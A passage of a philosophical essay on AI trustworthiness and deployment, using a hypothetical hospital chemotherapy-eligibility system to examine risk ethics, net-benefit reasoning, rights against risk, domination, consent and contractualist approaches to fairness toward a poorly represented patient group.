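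A system can also meet a standard written by its designers and still be wrong to deploy. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold predefined commitments. Designers typically specify these commitments, which include predictive performance, fairness and technical reliability. A government could commission a system for identifying dissidents and require it to be equally accurate for every ethnic group. The system could meet all its commitments, and using it would still be persecution.

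*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) gives a less extreme example. A health insurer uses an AI system to raise someone's premium or refuse her cover. She would probably distrust the system even if independent agencies had certified that it met every kind of requirement. The insurer could be acting permissibly despite her distrust, because some premiums ought to rise, but the certificates do not show that it is treating her fairly.

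These cases show that trustworthiness is not sufficient for permissible deployment. They do not refute the two-step argument, which claims only that trustworthiness is necessary, but they do show that "trustworthy" does not mean "permissible to deploy". If it did, the argument would need no further premise.

The European expert group's standard comes close to giving "trustworthy" that meaning, since the European Commission's summary says trustworthy AI must be lawful and ethical as well as robust. By that standard, the drone and the dissident-finder are untrustworthy. But a board applying the standard must decide whether using a system is ethical before it can call the system trustworthy, so it cannot then give untrustworthiness as the reason the use is unethical.

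Kelp and Simion add that being trustworthy does not even make it permissible for others to trust you. They imagine a joker who plants misleading evidence everywhere that an impeccably trustworthy person is a scoundrel. Nobody who has seen only that evidence may trust her. They compare her to a true claim that nobody has good reason to believe. This permission concerns what it is reasonable to think, but it has practical consequences. If a competitor forged trial results showing that an excellent diagnostic system killed patients, a hospital that had seen no other evidence would be reckless to use it.

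The strict linking premise is therefore false, at least if it covers every standard of trust. A weaker premise might still be true, but its defenders would have to identify which feature of an untrustworthy system gives people a reason not to deploy it. There are four main candidates.

### Untrustworthiness as evidence of harm

The most obvious explanation is that untrustworthy systems tend to hurt people. This explanation works best for performance failures, especially when a system's record looks good. Rathkopf and Heinrichs distinguish a model's reliability, which is how often it is right on test data of a given kind, from its robustness, which is how well its performance holds up when the data change. The hospital's figure of 99 per cent measures reliability. Its engineers obtained it from past patients, and future patients may differ in ways the engineers cannot foresee. Rathkopf and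 Heinrichs argue that nobody can systematically anticipate the nature or size of strange errors, and that many failures appear only after deployment. They also cite work by Finlayson and colleagues suggesting that medical AI is increasingly vulnerable to manipulated inputs, because medical data are fragmented and hospitals find it hard to update their infrastructure.

This kind of evidence can change how many errors the hospital should expect. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will do much worse on new patients than on old ones and misjudge 15 in 100, or 15,000 across the whole network. The expected number of errors is then 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 15,000, or 2,400. That is more than twice the number in the error table, but less than half of the doctors' 5,000. The system would lose its advantage over the doctors if the chance of this drop in performance reached about 29 per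 cent. A finding that the system makes strange errors, or that it could easily have failed on the cases it got right, is a reason to put the chance higher than the table alone suggests.

But evidence loses its value once people can directly observe what it was evidence for. If the hospital tested the system on new patients in ten cities and the system did as well as before, the hospital would learn much less about the risk from the board's verdict. And if the hospital's estimate of harm already allowed for strange errors, treating the system's untrustworthiness as a further objection would count the same harm twice.

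Category failures provide almost no evidence of this kind. Even with performance failures, how much the evidence counts depends on the alternative to deploying the system. Knowing that a mushroom is poisonous nearly settles whether to serve it, because the harm is nearly certain and the host could easily serve something else. People who learn that an AI system is untrustworthy rarely learn that much about the likely harm and the alternatives.

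### Inviting trust that a system does not deserve

Deployers usually want people to use their systems, and many want people to trust those systems. If a system does not deserve that trust, the deployer may be relying on users' false belief to get what it wants. Pritchard observes that developers design generative AI to interact in a way that invites users to treat it as another person. Computer scientists use the term "ELIZA effect", after an early chatbot, for the resulting mistake of thinking that a program reasons and understands because its output is fluent and humanlike.

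People can deceive others without lying. Pritchard mentions a car salesman who realises that a customer is badly mistaken about a car's condition and says nothing. The hospital would be doing much the same if it sent out the system's judgements on its usual letterhead and let patients assume that an oncologist had studied their records. If it also counted on that assumption to keep them from asking for a second opinion, it would be exploiting them.

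This objection to deployment applies to both kinds of failure. When a system performs badly, people who trust it run risks they don't know about. When it is the wrong kind of thing to trust, they may expect loyalty it cannot have, or tell it secrets they would only tell a friend. Even if the only harm is that they feel betrayed, they have still been misled. So a category failure can matter morally even when it is not evidence about the system's error rate.

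Critics make a similar complaint about the phrase "trustworthy AI". The European Commission's expert group wrote in its draft guidelines of December 2018 that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) reviews the objections that followed. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and said industry had invented the story as marketing. Others spoke of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to deflect criticism and regulation without behaving any better. Freiman worries that people who call AI trustworthy will start to hold it responsible, and that this will weaken the practice of holding people to account.

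The draft also contains a partial answer to Metzinger. The experts wrote that Europeans would get the full benefits of AI only if trustworthiness was ensured, so the stated plan was to make systems trustworthy before people trusted them. A label also deceives only those who take it to mean more than is true. If a system is tested and insured, a patient who reads "trustworthy" as "tested and insured" has not been deceived, but one who reads it as "looks after me" has. We would need surveys, rather than conceptual analysis, to find out how many patients read it each way.

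The complaint is about how people present a system, and the hospital can change that without changing the software. It could tell patients that a program will judge their eligibility, that its engineers cannot explain its mistakes, and that it has a better record than the doctors. Many organizations also deploy systems without inviting anyone to trust them. Nobody has to feel anything about the software that schedules a hospital's laundry, and the insurer's customer in *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* distrusts the system from the start, so even if the insurer wrongs her, it doesn't do so by abusing her trust.

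Honesty may be harder than it sounds, though. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may have to cover strange errors, and they admit that these will be hard to explain to people without technical training. Some users may also keep treating a chatbot as a friend after reading a notice that it isn't one. A deployer that knows this and profits from it cannot excuse itself by pointing to the notice.

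### Roles that call for someone who can be trusted

People sometimes seem to be owed more than a correct result. Suppose a court used software that gave the same sentences as the best judges in 99 cases out of 100. A convicted man who received the sentence he deserved might still complain that nobody had listened to his plea. Likewise, a robot might wash and feed a woman with dementia as competently as any nurse, and her family might still feel that they had left her on her own.

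Al offers some support for this thought, and raises the objections to Ryan's position only to answer them. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that the function of trust is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and that it can do this only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. Animals and institutions may be able to respond in this way, but narrow AI systems cannot. Al concludes that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and take responsibility.

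This is a claim about where to place trust. To reach a conclusion about deployment, it would need the further premise that some roles exist partly to give vulnerable people someone who will respond to their trust. A judge has power over a defendant who cannot walk away, and a carer has power over someone who may not be able to complain. If part of the job is to treat a person's dependence as a reason to take care, then a machine that cannot do this leaves part of the job undone, however good its results are. Of the four explanations, only this one makes a category failure count against deployment even when the system is accurate and the deployer is completely open about it.

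It is hard to say which roles are like this. People once dealt with a bank clerk whenever they wanted cash, and few would claim that cash machines wrong them by lacking goodwill. A role might qualify if the person who fills it exercises discretion over someone who is vulnerable and cannot easily leave. By that test judges and carers qualify and bank clerks don't. Oncologists are somewhere in between. Patients depend on them heavily, but judging eligibility for chemotherapy is only one part of what an oncologist does. A person would still fill the role if a doctor took that judgement from the system but continued to examine the patient, explain the result, hear her objections and take responsibility for the outcome.

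The people involved might also waive the claim. Someone who finds it humiliating to be washed by a stranger may prefer a machine, and it would be odd to insist on a human for his sake. The alternatives also matter. If the only available judge takes bribes, defendants already lack a judge they can trust, even though he is the right kind of thing to trust. If accurate software replaced him, they would lose only the possibility of a trustworthy judge. That possibility has some value, since an honest judge may replace a corrupt one, but a defendant facing ten years in prison because he could not pay a bribe has reason to prefer the software.

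### What deployment reveals about the deployer

A woman who tells a friend's secret to a notorious gossip shows that she cannot keep secrets, even if the gossip keeps quiet. Perhaps deploying an untrustworthy system is wrong in the same way, because it shows that the deployer does not take proper care of the people who depend on the system. This explanation blames the deployer, who can be morally at fault. It also fits the view of Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose arguments Freiman summarises, that when AI causes damage, we need to be able to hold the humans behind it to account, as we do with carmakers. She does not accept that a system's complexity makes this impossible, since companies are also complex and still have to answer for what they do.

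What a deployer reveals depends on what it knew and how it responded. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers are not to blame for failing to predict a strange error that nobody could have predicted. But engineers who study a model's ordinary errors carelessly, or ignore their findings when deciding how to deploy it, are partly to blame for the resulting harm. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur is also responsible for planning for them. And if developers or operators conceal the problem, they are culpable when patients suffer harm that they could not have foreseen.

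A system's design can also reveal something good about its deployers. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* points out that one weapon may be less effective than another because it has safeguards that make it more moral, or that show its deployers sincerely respect the laws of war. Its failure to meet a purely military standard would then be a reason to think better of them.

This explanation assumes what it should explain. Telling the gossip reveals that the woman is untrustworthy because it already breached her friend's confidence. Similarly, a hospital that uses a system with known faults reveals something bad about itself only if using it was careless, dishonest or otherwise objectionable. The clinic with one oncologist and a four-month queue uses the same software, but it explains the system's record and lets patients refuse, and it seems to reveal nothing discreditable about itself. An action can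 also reveal bad character without being wrong. A company might deploy an excellent system purely out of greed, and its customers would still have no complaint about the deployment.

Still, an untrustworthy deployer can undermine the argument for deploying its system. If a hospital hid the first cases in which its system went wrong, patients would also have reason to doubt the error table used to justify the deployment, since the hospital compiled it.

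### If nobody can make the system trustworthy

Dywer (2023), in *The Overdemandingness of AI Ethics*, argues that much of AI ethics demands the impossible. Her argument uses the principle that "ought" implies "can", which she calls the Voluntarist Principle:

1. If people are genuinely unable to do something, they have no moral obligation to do it.
2. It is impossible to ensure that decision systems based on deep learning are trustworthy, or to make the workings of such systems transparent in a way that most ordinary people would understand. (Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI, in which a large network learns from examples.)
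3. So nobody has a moral obligation to do either.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that people may deploy these systems. A man who has just drunk a bottle of wine cannot be sober in five minutes, so he has no obligation to be. But he does have a duty either to be sober or not to drive, and since he cannot be sober, he must not drive. Similarly, a deployer might have a duty either to make a system trustworthy or not to deploy it. Nobody is forced to deploy a system, so deployers can always fulfil this duty, and if a system can't be made trustworthy, that would be a reason not to deploy it.

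The reply shows that a duty not to deploy untrustworthy AI would be consistent with Dywer's principle, but not that anyone has that duty. The drunk man's duty not to drive comes from the danger to other people on the road. A duty not to deploy would need a comparable source, such as harm, deception or the demands of a role. But if the man's passenger is bleeding to death and no ambulance can reach them, it may be right for him to drive. A hospital that cannot find enough oncologists is in a similar position, because its patients may die during a four-month wait for a judgement.

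The second premise also depends on the standard. Nobody can give today's systems any goodwill, whereas engineers can make them more accurate and robust, though they cannot guarantee either quality. Dywer suspects that critics hold AI, and the people who design and deploy it, to higher moral standards than people hold one another. She has a point if the board rejects the system because its engineers cannot guarantee its judgements, since no one can guarantee an oncologist's judgements either. She considers the reply that AI deserves stricter standards because it is more powerful than an ordinary person, and asks why anyone would then judge it by concepts made for ordinary people. She ends by asking whether a notion richer than mere reliability but weaker than trust would do better.

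### Where this leaves the hospital

If the board calls the system untrustworthy because it makes strange errors, the hospital has a pro tanto reason not to deploy it. The strength of that reason depends on how much worse the system might do on new patients than on earlier ones. The expected harm may be so great, compared with the alternative, that deployment is forbidden. But the hospital would then also have to reject a trustworthy system with the same prospects, so deployment would be forbidden because of the expected harm rather than because the system is untrustworthy.

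If the board means that patients will mistake the system for a doctor who cares about them, the hospital has a strong reason to prevent this. Deceiving seriously ill people about who is judging their case is wrong in all but extraordinary circumstances, so this reason comes close to prohibiting deceptive deployment. It rules out deployment altogether only if the hospital cannot deploy the system without deceiving patients.

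The board might instead mean that software cannot respond to a patient's trust. That would be a reason against putting software in sole charge of her care, and if her claim to a human doctor is strong enough, it might rule out doing so however accurate the software becomes. It would not rule out a doctor using the system's judgement. The argument for a prohibition is stronger for a judge passing sentence, because less of the judge's role remains once the system has decided the sentence. But this argument assumes that defendants are owed a person who can respond to them, and someone who cares only about correct sentences will reject that claim.

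The hospital's own character adds no separate reason, though it affects whether anyone should believe its figures.

These distinctions also matter when two systems have identical error tables but only one meets the standard. If the standard is robustness, the hospital should choose the system that passes, because its record is more likely to last. If the standard is goodwill, no current software can meet it, so that standard can help the hospital choose only when one of the options is a person.

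## When is it permissible to expose other people to risk?

A hospital that hesitates to use an AI system because of its strange errors is worrying about harm that may never happen. Almost everything people do, including driving to work and lighting a gas stove, carries some risk of harming someone else, and most of it is plainly permissible. A theory of risk has to explain which risks people may impose on one another, and why.

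### The problem of paralysis

A right not to be put at risk by other people would explain why a man wrongs his sleeping friend by playing Russian roulette on her, even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. But drivers put pedestrians at risk too, and so does anyone who throws a frisbee in a crowded park. If it is always wrong to infringe the right, almost every act is wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* quotes Robert Nozick, who raised the problem by asking how low the probability of harm can be for an act still to violate someone's rights.

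The hospital exposes its patients to risk whatever it does. Both doctors and the system can make wrong judgements, and closing the oncology department would leave the patients' cancers untreated. A right that rules out all of these options does not help the hospital choose between them. It would also take away most of the freedom of the people it protects, which is one reason Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that respect the rights of those who impose risks as well as those who bear them.

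### Net benefit, and a group that loses

The simplest way out is to drop the right and compare totals. On this view, an act that imposes a risk is permissible if its expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative. The expected value of an act *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*),

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if someone does *a*, and v(*o*) is how good or bad that outcome is. If each wrong answer counts as −1 and each right answer as 0, keeping the doctors has an expected value of −5,000 and switching to the system has one of −1,000.

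Now suppose that an audit shows where the system's 1,000 errors fall. Of the network's patients, 10,000 belong to a group that rarely appears in the records from which the system learned. The doctors misjudge 5 per cent of every group, but the system does not:

| | Doctors' errors | System's errors | Change in each patient's chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group (10,000) | 500 (5%) | 700 (7%) | up 2 percentage points |
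| Everyone else (90,000) | 4,500 (5%) | 300 (0.33%) | down 4.67 points |
| All patients | 5,000 | 1,000 | down 4 points |

The total is the same as before, so the expected value is still −1,000 and the hospital should still switch.

The group is worse off than the percentages show. In the original error table, the system was wrong and the doctor right for only 200 patients. The group has 200 more errors under the system than under the doctors, so all 200 patients who lose by the switch must belong to it. All 4,200 patients who gain belong to the rest, so the system corrects none of the doctors' mistakes about the group.

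The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, so it gives the same result whoever the errors affect. As *Risk Ethics* points out, this means that a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and that exposing someone else to a danger for some advantage is morally no different from exposing yourself to it. Most of us think there is a difference. A patient may accept a worse chance of a correct diagnosis in return for something she wants, but it does not follow that the hospital may accept it for her in return for something other patients want.

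A defender of net benefit can reply that the hospital could use the doctors for the group and the system for everyone else, which would lead to 500 + 300 = 800 errors rather than 1,000. This is a good reply, and a hospital that can afford the arrangement should adopt it. But on the net benefit view, the reason to adopt it is that it prevents 200 errors, not that the hospital owes anything to the group. If the money spent on keeping the doctors could instead fund a screening programme that prevented 201 equally serious mistakes among the other patients, the hospital would have to drop the doctors and leave the group with the system.

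One could also build fairness into the values by counting a loss to the group more heavily than a gain to the others. This would reverse the verdict only if each of the 200 extra errors counted more than 21 times as much as each of the 4,200 errors that the switch prevents. Anyone proposing such a weight would have to defend it, presumably by appealing to what the group can claim, which the formula left out.

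Another reply is that always choosing the option with the best total outcome will benefit everyone over a lifetime, since those who lose from one decision gain from others. That may be true when losses fall at random, but these losses fall on the kinds of people who rarely appear in the hospital's records. A second system trained on the same records would probably fail the same people.

The formula also needs probabilities, which people rarely know. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that probabilities are strictly known only in textbook cases about fair dice and coins, and that elsewhere we treat them as known for simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented history from experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need much more updating. The doctors' 5 per cent resembles the well-documented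 failure rate, while the system's 7 per cent is closer to the experts' estimates, particularly as the group is small and poorly recorded.

### Rights that can give way

A right against being exposed to risk would forbid nearly all action only if rights were absolute. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that rights are not absolute and defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them.

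Suppose a man needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away on holiday. He may take it, but he then owes her compensation. He would not owe this if she had no right to the drug, so he seems to have permissibly infringed her right. McCarthy rejects the alternative view that she only ever had a right that he not take the drug *impermissibly*. He argues that such a right explains nothing, because we would already have to know whether the man may take the drug to know whether taking it infringes the right.

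McCarthy adopts Judith Thomson's (1990) idea that, for an infringement to be permissible, the good that comes of it must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person whose right it is. Saving a life justifies taking the neighbour's drug, but the pleasure of a glass of wine would not, and neither would saving a life if she needed the drug to save her own. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as heavy a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred-unit harm.

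On this view, the more a risk burdens someone, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. An ordinary drive burdens pedestrians so little that convenience justifies it. Speeding needs a stronger justification, such as having a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent burdens her so much that normally no benefit would justify it.

Intentions may matter as well. McCarthy compares two activities that each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing a man called Jones. One is a Sunday drive, and the other is a game of Russian roulette played on Jones, using a gun with one bullet and a million chambers. Many people think only the game is wrong, even if the driver and the player get the same pleasure. McCarthy suggests that people who judge this way are responding to the player's intentions, and that a theory of rights can take these into account.

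Thomson herself rejects the Risk Thesis, partly because it implies that driving past a stranger infringes her rights if there is a one-in-ten-million chance of killing her. McCarthy opposes the alternative view that people have a right only against *high* risks. His best argument is a case in which Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will bear a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each bear a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose that "high" begins at 1 in 100,000. Then using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and one for the river.

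A threshold would not help the hospital decide whether to use the system. If a wrong judgement about chemotherapy is a serious harm, any plausible threshold would rule out the doctors as well as the system, because error rates of 5 and 7 per cent are both far above it.

The sliding scale has the opposite weakness, because once rights give way to sufficient benefits, it is hard to see how the theory differs from a net-benefit test that gives extra weight to the right-holder's losses. McCarthy says that the good must be greater than the burden, probably much greater, and perhaps also that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. If we add up gains across people, the switch prevents 21 errors for every one it causes. If we compare individuals, each patient outside the group gains 4.67 percentage points and each member of the group loses 2, a ratio of only about 2.3 to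 1. McCarthy leaves how much is enough largely to intuition, and he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights and burdens add up. A hospital that followed his account would therefore know what to weigh but could still defend either choice.

McCarthy holds that some duties remain even when the benefits are large enough to justify the risk. One is to compensate. The hospital could pay everyone in the group for the extra risk, or promise to pay only those whom the risk ends up harming. McCarthy prefers the promise for most risks. If it is certain to be kept, it leaves the person no worse off however things turn out. It also requires far fewer payments, and nobody has to work out the probabilities in advance. The promise works well for a dented car but less well for a woman who dies because she did not get chemotherapy, since no payment can make her as well off as she would have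 been. The hospital also might not know whom to pay. Of the 700 group members whom the system misjudges, the doctors would have misjudged 500 too, and the hospital could identify the other 200 only by comparing the system's judgments with what a doctor would have said.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds problems with both thresholds and compensation as ways of saving a right against risk.

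### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, a right that holds unless something overrides it. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of a just social practice of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also benefits from being allowed to drive.

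Let *b* be what a person gains from a practice and *r* the expected harm she bears from it. Net benefit requires only that the sum of *b* − *r* over everybody be positive, whereas Hansson requires *b* − *r* to be positive for each person. In the hospital, the sum is 4,000 correct judgements in favour of the switch, but *b* − *r* is −0.02 for each member of the group. The switch therefore fails Hansson's test, because the group gets a less accurate service so that others can have a more accurate one.

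In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, from 2018, Hansson recommends identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. A motorist usually has all three roles. In the hospital case, the group bears an extra risk, the managers make the decision and other patients benefit.

Hansson's test must be met for every person, but this need not bring paralysis back, because the test applies to a practice as a whole. It would be absurd to let a man who never travels veto roads because he would be safer without them. Hansson can reply that the man only has to gain from the whole road system, which also brings him groceries and, one day, an ambulance. He does not have to gain from each car that passes his house.

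But the hospital's managers could give the same reply. They might say that the practice is the whole health service rather than the chemotherapy system, and that the money they save on oncologists will pay for faster surgery, from which members of the group will gain more than they lose. Almost any bad bargain can look good as part of a large enough package. The requirement of justice is needed here, and a natural way to apply it is to ask whether the hospital could provide the rest of the package without the bad part. If it could pay for faster surgery and still let doctors judge the group's cases, the surgery does not justify the extra errors.

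The divided arrangement, with doctors for the group and the system for everyone else, does much better on this test. The other 90,000 patients get a more accurate judgement. The group keeps its 5 per cent error rate and may well get a shorter wait, since the oncologists have far fewer cases to judge. The hospital therefore owes the group at least this arrangement, even if it costs somewhat more than using the system for everybody.

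### Risks that never turn into harm

If the hospital uses the system for everyone, 9,800 members of the group will get the same answer a doctor would have given them. Do they have any complaint?

One answer is that a risk is itself a harm. Harm in this debate usually means a setback to a person's interests, and a risk can cause one indirectly, for instance by frightening her. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* accepts that risks can cause harm in this way but denies that merely being at risk makes anyone's life go worse. Thomas Rowe likewise argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021) that attempts to show that risk is a harm in itself fail. The sleeping friend, for example, wakes up uninjured and unafraid, with the same day ahead of her, and it is hard to name anything she has lost. Rowe's conclusion does not make the game permissible, because a man can wrong someone without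 harming her, but it does mean that something other than harm must explain the wrong.

John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can reduce their options. He relies on Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, and compares imposing a risk with laying a trap. If someone hides a deadly trap on one of the paths across a field, a walker has fewer safe ways to cross, even if she takes another path. Similarly, the hospital's patients used to have the option of a judgement with a 5 per cent chance of error, and members of the group have lost that option if they cannot go elsewhere. This explains why it matters whether another clinic is nearby.

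Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of Oberdiek's argument, stresses that he means it to apply to risk itself, apart from any injury or distress that follows. It objects that such a risk limits someone's options only metaphorically. The trap would have killed anyone who took that path, whereas an option whose risk was never going to turn into harm was in fact safe all along, although nobody could have known it. Oberdiek could reply that people have to choose on the evidence they have, and that they can't sensibly count on a path that might be deadly. This reply helps with the patients, who have choices to make, but helps less with the woman who sleeps through the Russian roulette and has none to make until it is over.

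In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) raise a more general objection to both approaches. If it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and this seems true whatever makes the thing wrong. Suppose a man has promised to feed a neighbour's cat and tosses a coin to decide whether to bother. He treats his promise badly even if the coin lands in favour of going. The obvious explanation is that he promised, and we don't need to find an option that his neighbour lost. Similarly, the reasons it is wrong to risk someone's life presumably have a lot to do with the reasons it is wrong to kill her.

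If that is right, the 9,800 patients may have a complaint even though nothing bad has happened to them, because the hospital gambled, without sufficient reason, with the accurate judgement it owed them. But they have this complaint only if the hospital lacked a sufficient reason, so we still do not know which gambles it may take.

### Risks at someone else's discretion

In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used them. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would have skipped her shift if she had known. Although she did not catch the virus, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think her employers wronged her, because her safety depended on what they chose to do and she could do little about it.

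Maheshwari and Nyholm take the idea of domination from republican political philosophy, especially from Philip Pettit. On this view, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere with her at will and with impunity. An enslaved man with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. They hold that imposing a risk can be an exercise of such power. In the typical case, the person who imposes the risk has more power, the person who bears it cannot leave without serious loss, and nothing forces the more powerful person to take her interests into account. Unequal power is not strictly necessary, since two drunk drivers can dominate each other.

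The account explains why patients would still have a complaint even if the hospital's system were fair to the group. Suppose the managers fixed the system so that every patient had the same 1 per cent chance of an error, but kept the power to replace it overnight with a cheaper one, without telling anyone or answering to anyone. The patients would be safe only as long as the managers wanted them to be. Compensation would not solve this, because a person can receive it and remain just as dependent. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people a part in the decision, with ways to contest it and hold the decision-makers to account.

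One objection is that the real wrong lies in the existing relationship, since employers had power over cleaners long before the pandemic. A reply is that domination comes in degrees and covers different areas of life, so an employer who already controls a cleaner's hours can dominate her further by taking control of her health.

The account may also seem too broad, since the frisbee player exposes other people in the park to risk at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that his power gives only a pro tanto reason against the game, which the benefits of letting people play can outweigh. This reply is sensible but hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an emergency doctor has enormous discretion over an unconscious patient, and it would be wrong to withhold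 treatment until a committee had met.

It is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping baby or dog, even though neither has the status of a free citizen to lose. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that some risks are wrong for reasons other than the loss of that status.

Domination also cannot be the only thing wrong with the unequal system. Suppose the hospital let all its patients vote on the switch, after a full debate and with a right of appeal. The managers would no longer be acting at their own discretion, but the 90,000 could outvote the 10,000, who would still end up with a less accurate service than before.

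### Consent, and people whom nobody can ask

When a patient agrees to a risk, the hospital gains a justification that adding up benefits and harms cannot provide. On McCarthy's account, consent makes it permissible to do what would otherwise infringe a right, which is why researchers may expose a volunteer to radiation but not a passer-by. He adds that even when the benefits alone would justify imposing a risk, people ought to ask for consent first, though they do not always need to get it. They need not ask if doing so would be too burdensome, as it was for the man whose neighbour was on holiday.

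The hospital has no such excuse, because it knows its patients' names and sees them before it decides on their treatment. But if it tells everyone that the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that is true of the patients as a whole and badly misleading for the group, whose members would be agreeing to a risk seven times as large as the one described. Patients also need an alternative to the system. If the hospital has already dismissed its oncologists, a patient who refuses the system gets no judgement at all, so agreeing to it shows only that she prefers a 7 per cent chance of error to being left without care.

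Consent is possible here largely because each patient can accept or refuse the risk without deciding for anyone else. The hospital can use the system for patients who agree and send the others to a doctor.

Bystanders are in a different position. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars being tested on their streets. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote the wife of a man whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Her complaint is fair, but it is not obvious how the company could have obtained consent from every resident and every visitor who might cross the road. A car on a public street endangers people whether or not they have agreed to it, so if everyone's consent were required, a single refusal would have to stop the trial. If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could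 drive an ordinary car either.

A risk that one person accepts can spread to someone who has not accepted it. Ms Carrion worried that she might have passed the virus to her husband, who was already ill. If her employers had told her everything and paid her well, she could have agreed to the risk for herself, but not for him.

Bystanders do not consent to a risk just by staying where they are. A family that stays in Chandler may be unable to afford to move. A company can reduce its power to act at will by consulting residents, publishing its safety record and giving elected representatives the power to stop a trial. But a council that approves the trial has not obtained the consent of those who voted against it, let alone their children. The company has to be able to justify the risk to them on other grounds, for example that they gain from safer streets themselves or, as contractualists would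 put it, that they could not reasonably reject a principle that allows it.

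## Should a risk be judged by people's prospects or by the harm that results?

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes two limits that T. M. Scanlon's version places on reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to someone in their own position, so they cannot combine their complaints. Under the greater burden principle, people cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

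In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Saving him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we added up their annoyance, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. A contractualist compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's individually, and no viewer's is nearly as strong.

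This method helps the hospital's minority group, whom the doctors judge more accurately than the system does. On the net benefit view, the hospital should give up the group's doctors for a screening programme that would prevent 201 mistakes among the other 90,000 patients. The programme would lower each of those patients' risk of a mistake by only about 0.2 percentage points, while losing the doctors would raise each group member's risk by 2 points. Each member's complaint is therefore about nine times as strong as each other patient's, so the hospital should pay for the doctors.

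That comparison measures a complaint by someone's chance of suffering an error. Ex ante contractualists think this is the right measure because it reflects each person's prospects when the hospital decides. Ex post contractualists measure complaints by the full harm that people will foreseeably suffer, even if nobody yet knows who they are. They too judge the hospital's decision before its results are known.

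### The hospital's choice, worked both ways

Suppose nobody has done the audit that revealed the group's higher error rate, and the hospital has only the original error table. Let *H* be how bad a wrong judgement is.

Ex ante, switching from the doctors to the system lowers every patient's chance of a wrong judgement from 5 to 1 per cent, and so lowers their expected burden from 0.05*H* to 0.01*H*, which leaves no one with reason to reject the switch.

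Ex post, the switch harms 200 patients whom a doctor would have judged correctly, while keeping the doctors harms 4,200 others. Each of these patients has a complaint of *H*, so the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal and the greater burden principle does not settle the matter. Scanlon argues that an additional person on one side should break such a tie, since otherwise her life would make no difference to the decision. Not all contractualists accept this, but if he is right, the hospital should switch.

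So both methods favour the system, though the ex post argument depends on the errors being about equally bad. Suppose instead that all 200 patients died from missing a treatment that would have saved them, while the 4,200 recovered from chemotherapy they didn't need. Then there would be no tie to break, and the hospital would have to keep its doctors. An ex post contractualist on the review board would therefore want to know what each kind of mistake does to patients.

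Both methods agree with a simple count of errors, which is consistent with Fried's argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She concludes that many contractualist principles about risk are really forms of aggregation, and that the others would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct. Morgan-Knapp replies in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015) that ex ante contractualism agrees with a net-benefit test when everyone can expect to gain, but not when some people can expect to lose.

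The audit creates this situation, because members of the group can now expect to lose while everyone else gains. Morgan-Knapp suggests that regulators should allow a risky activity only if its expected value is not negative for anyone, which would rule out the switch. He recognizes that this requirement could also rule out almost all industry, and he turns to Hansson's idea of judging whole practices instead.

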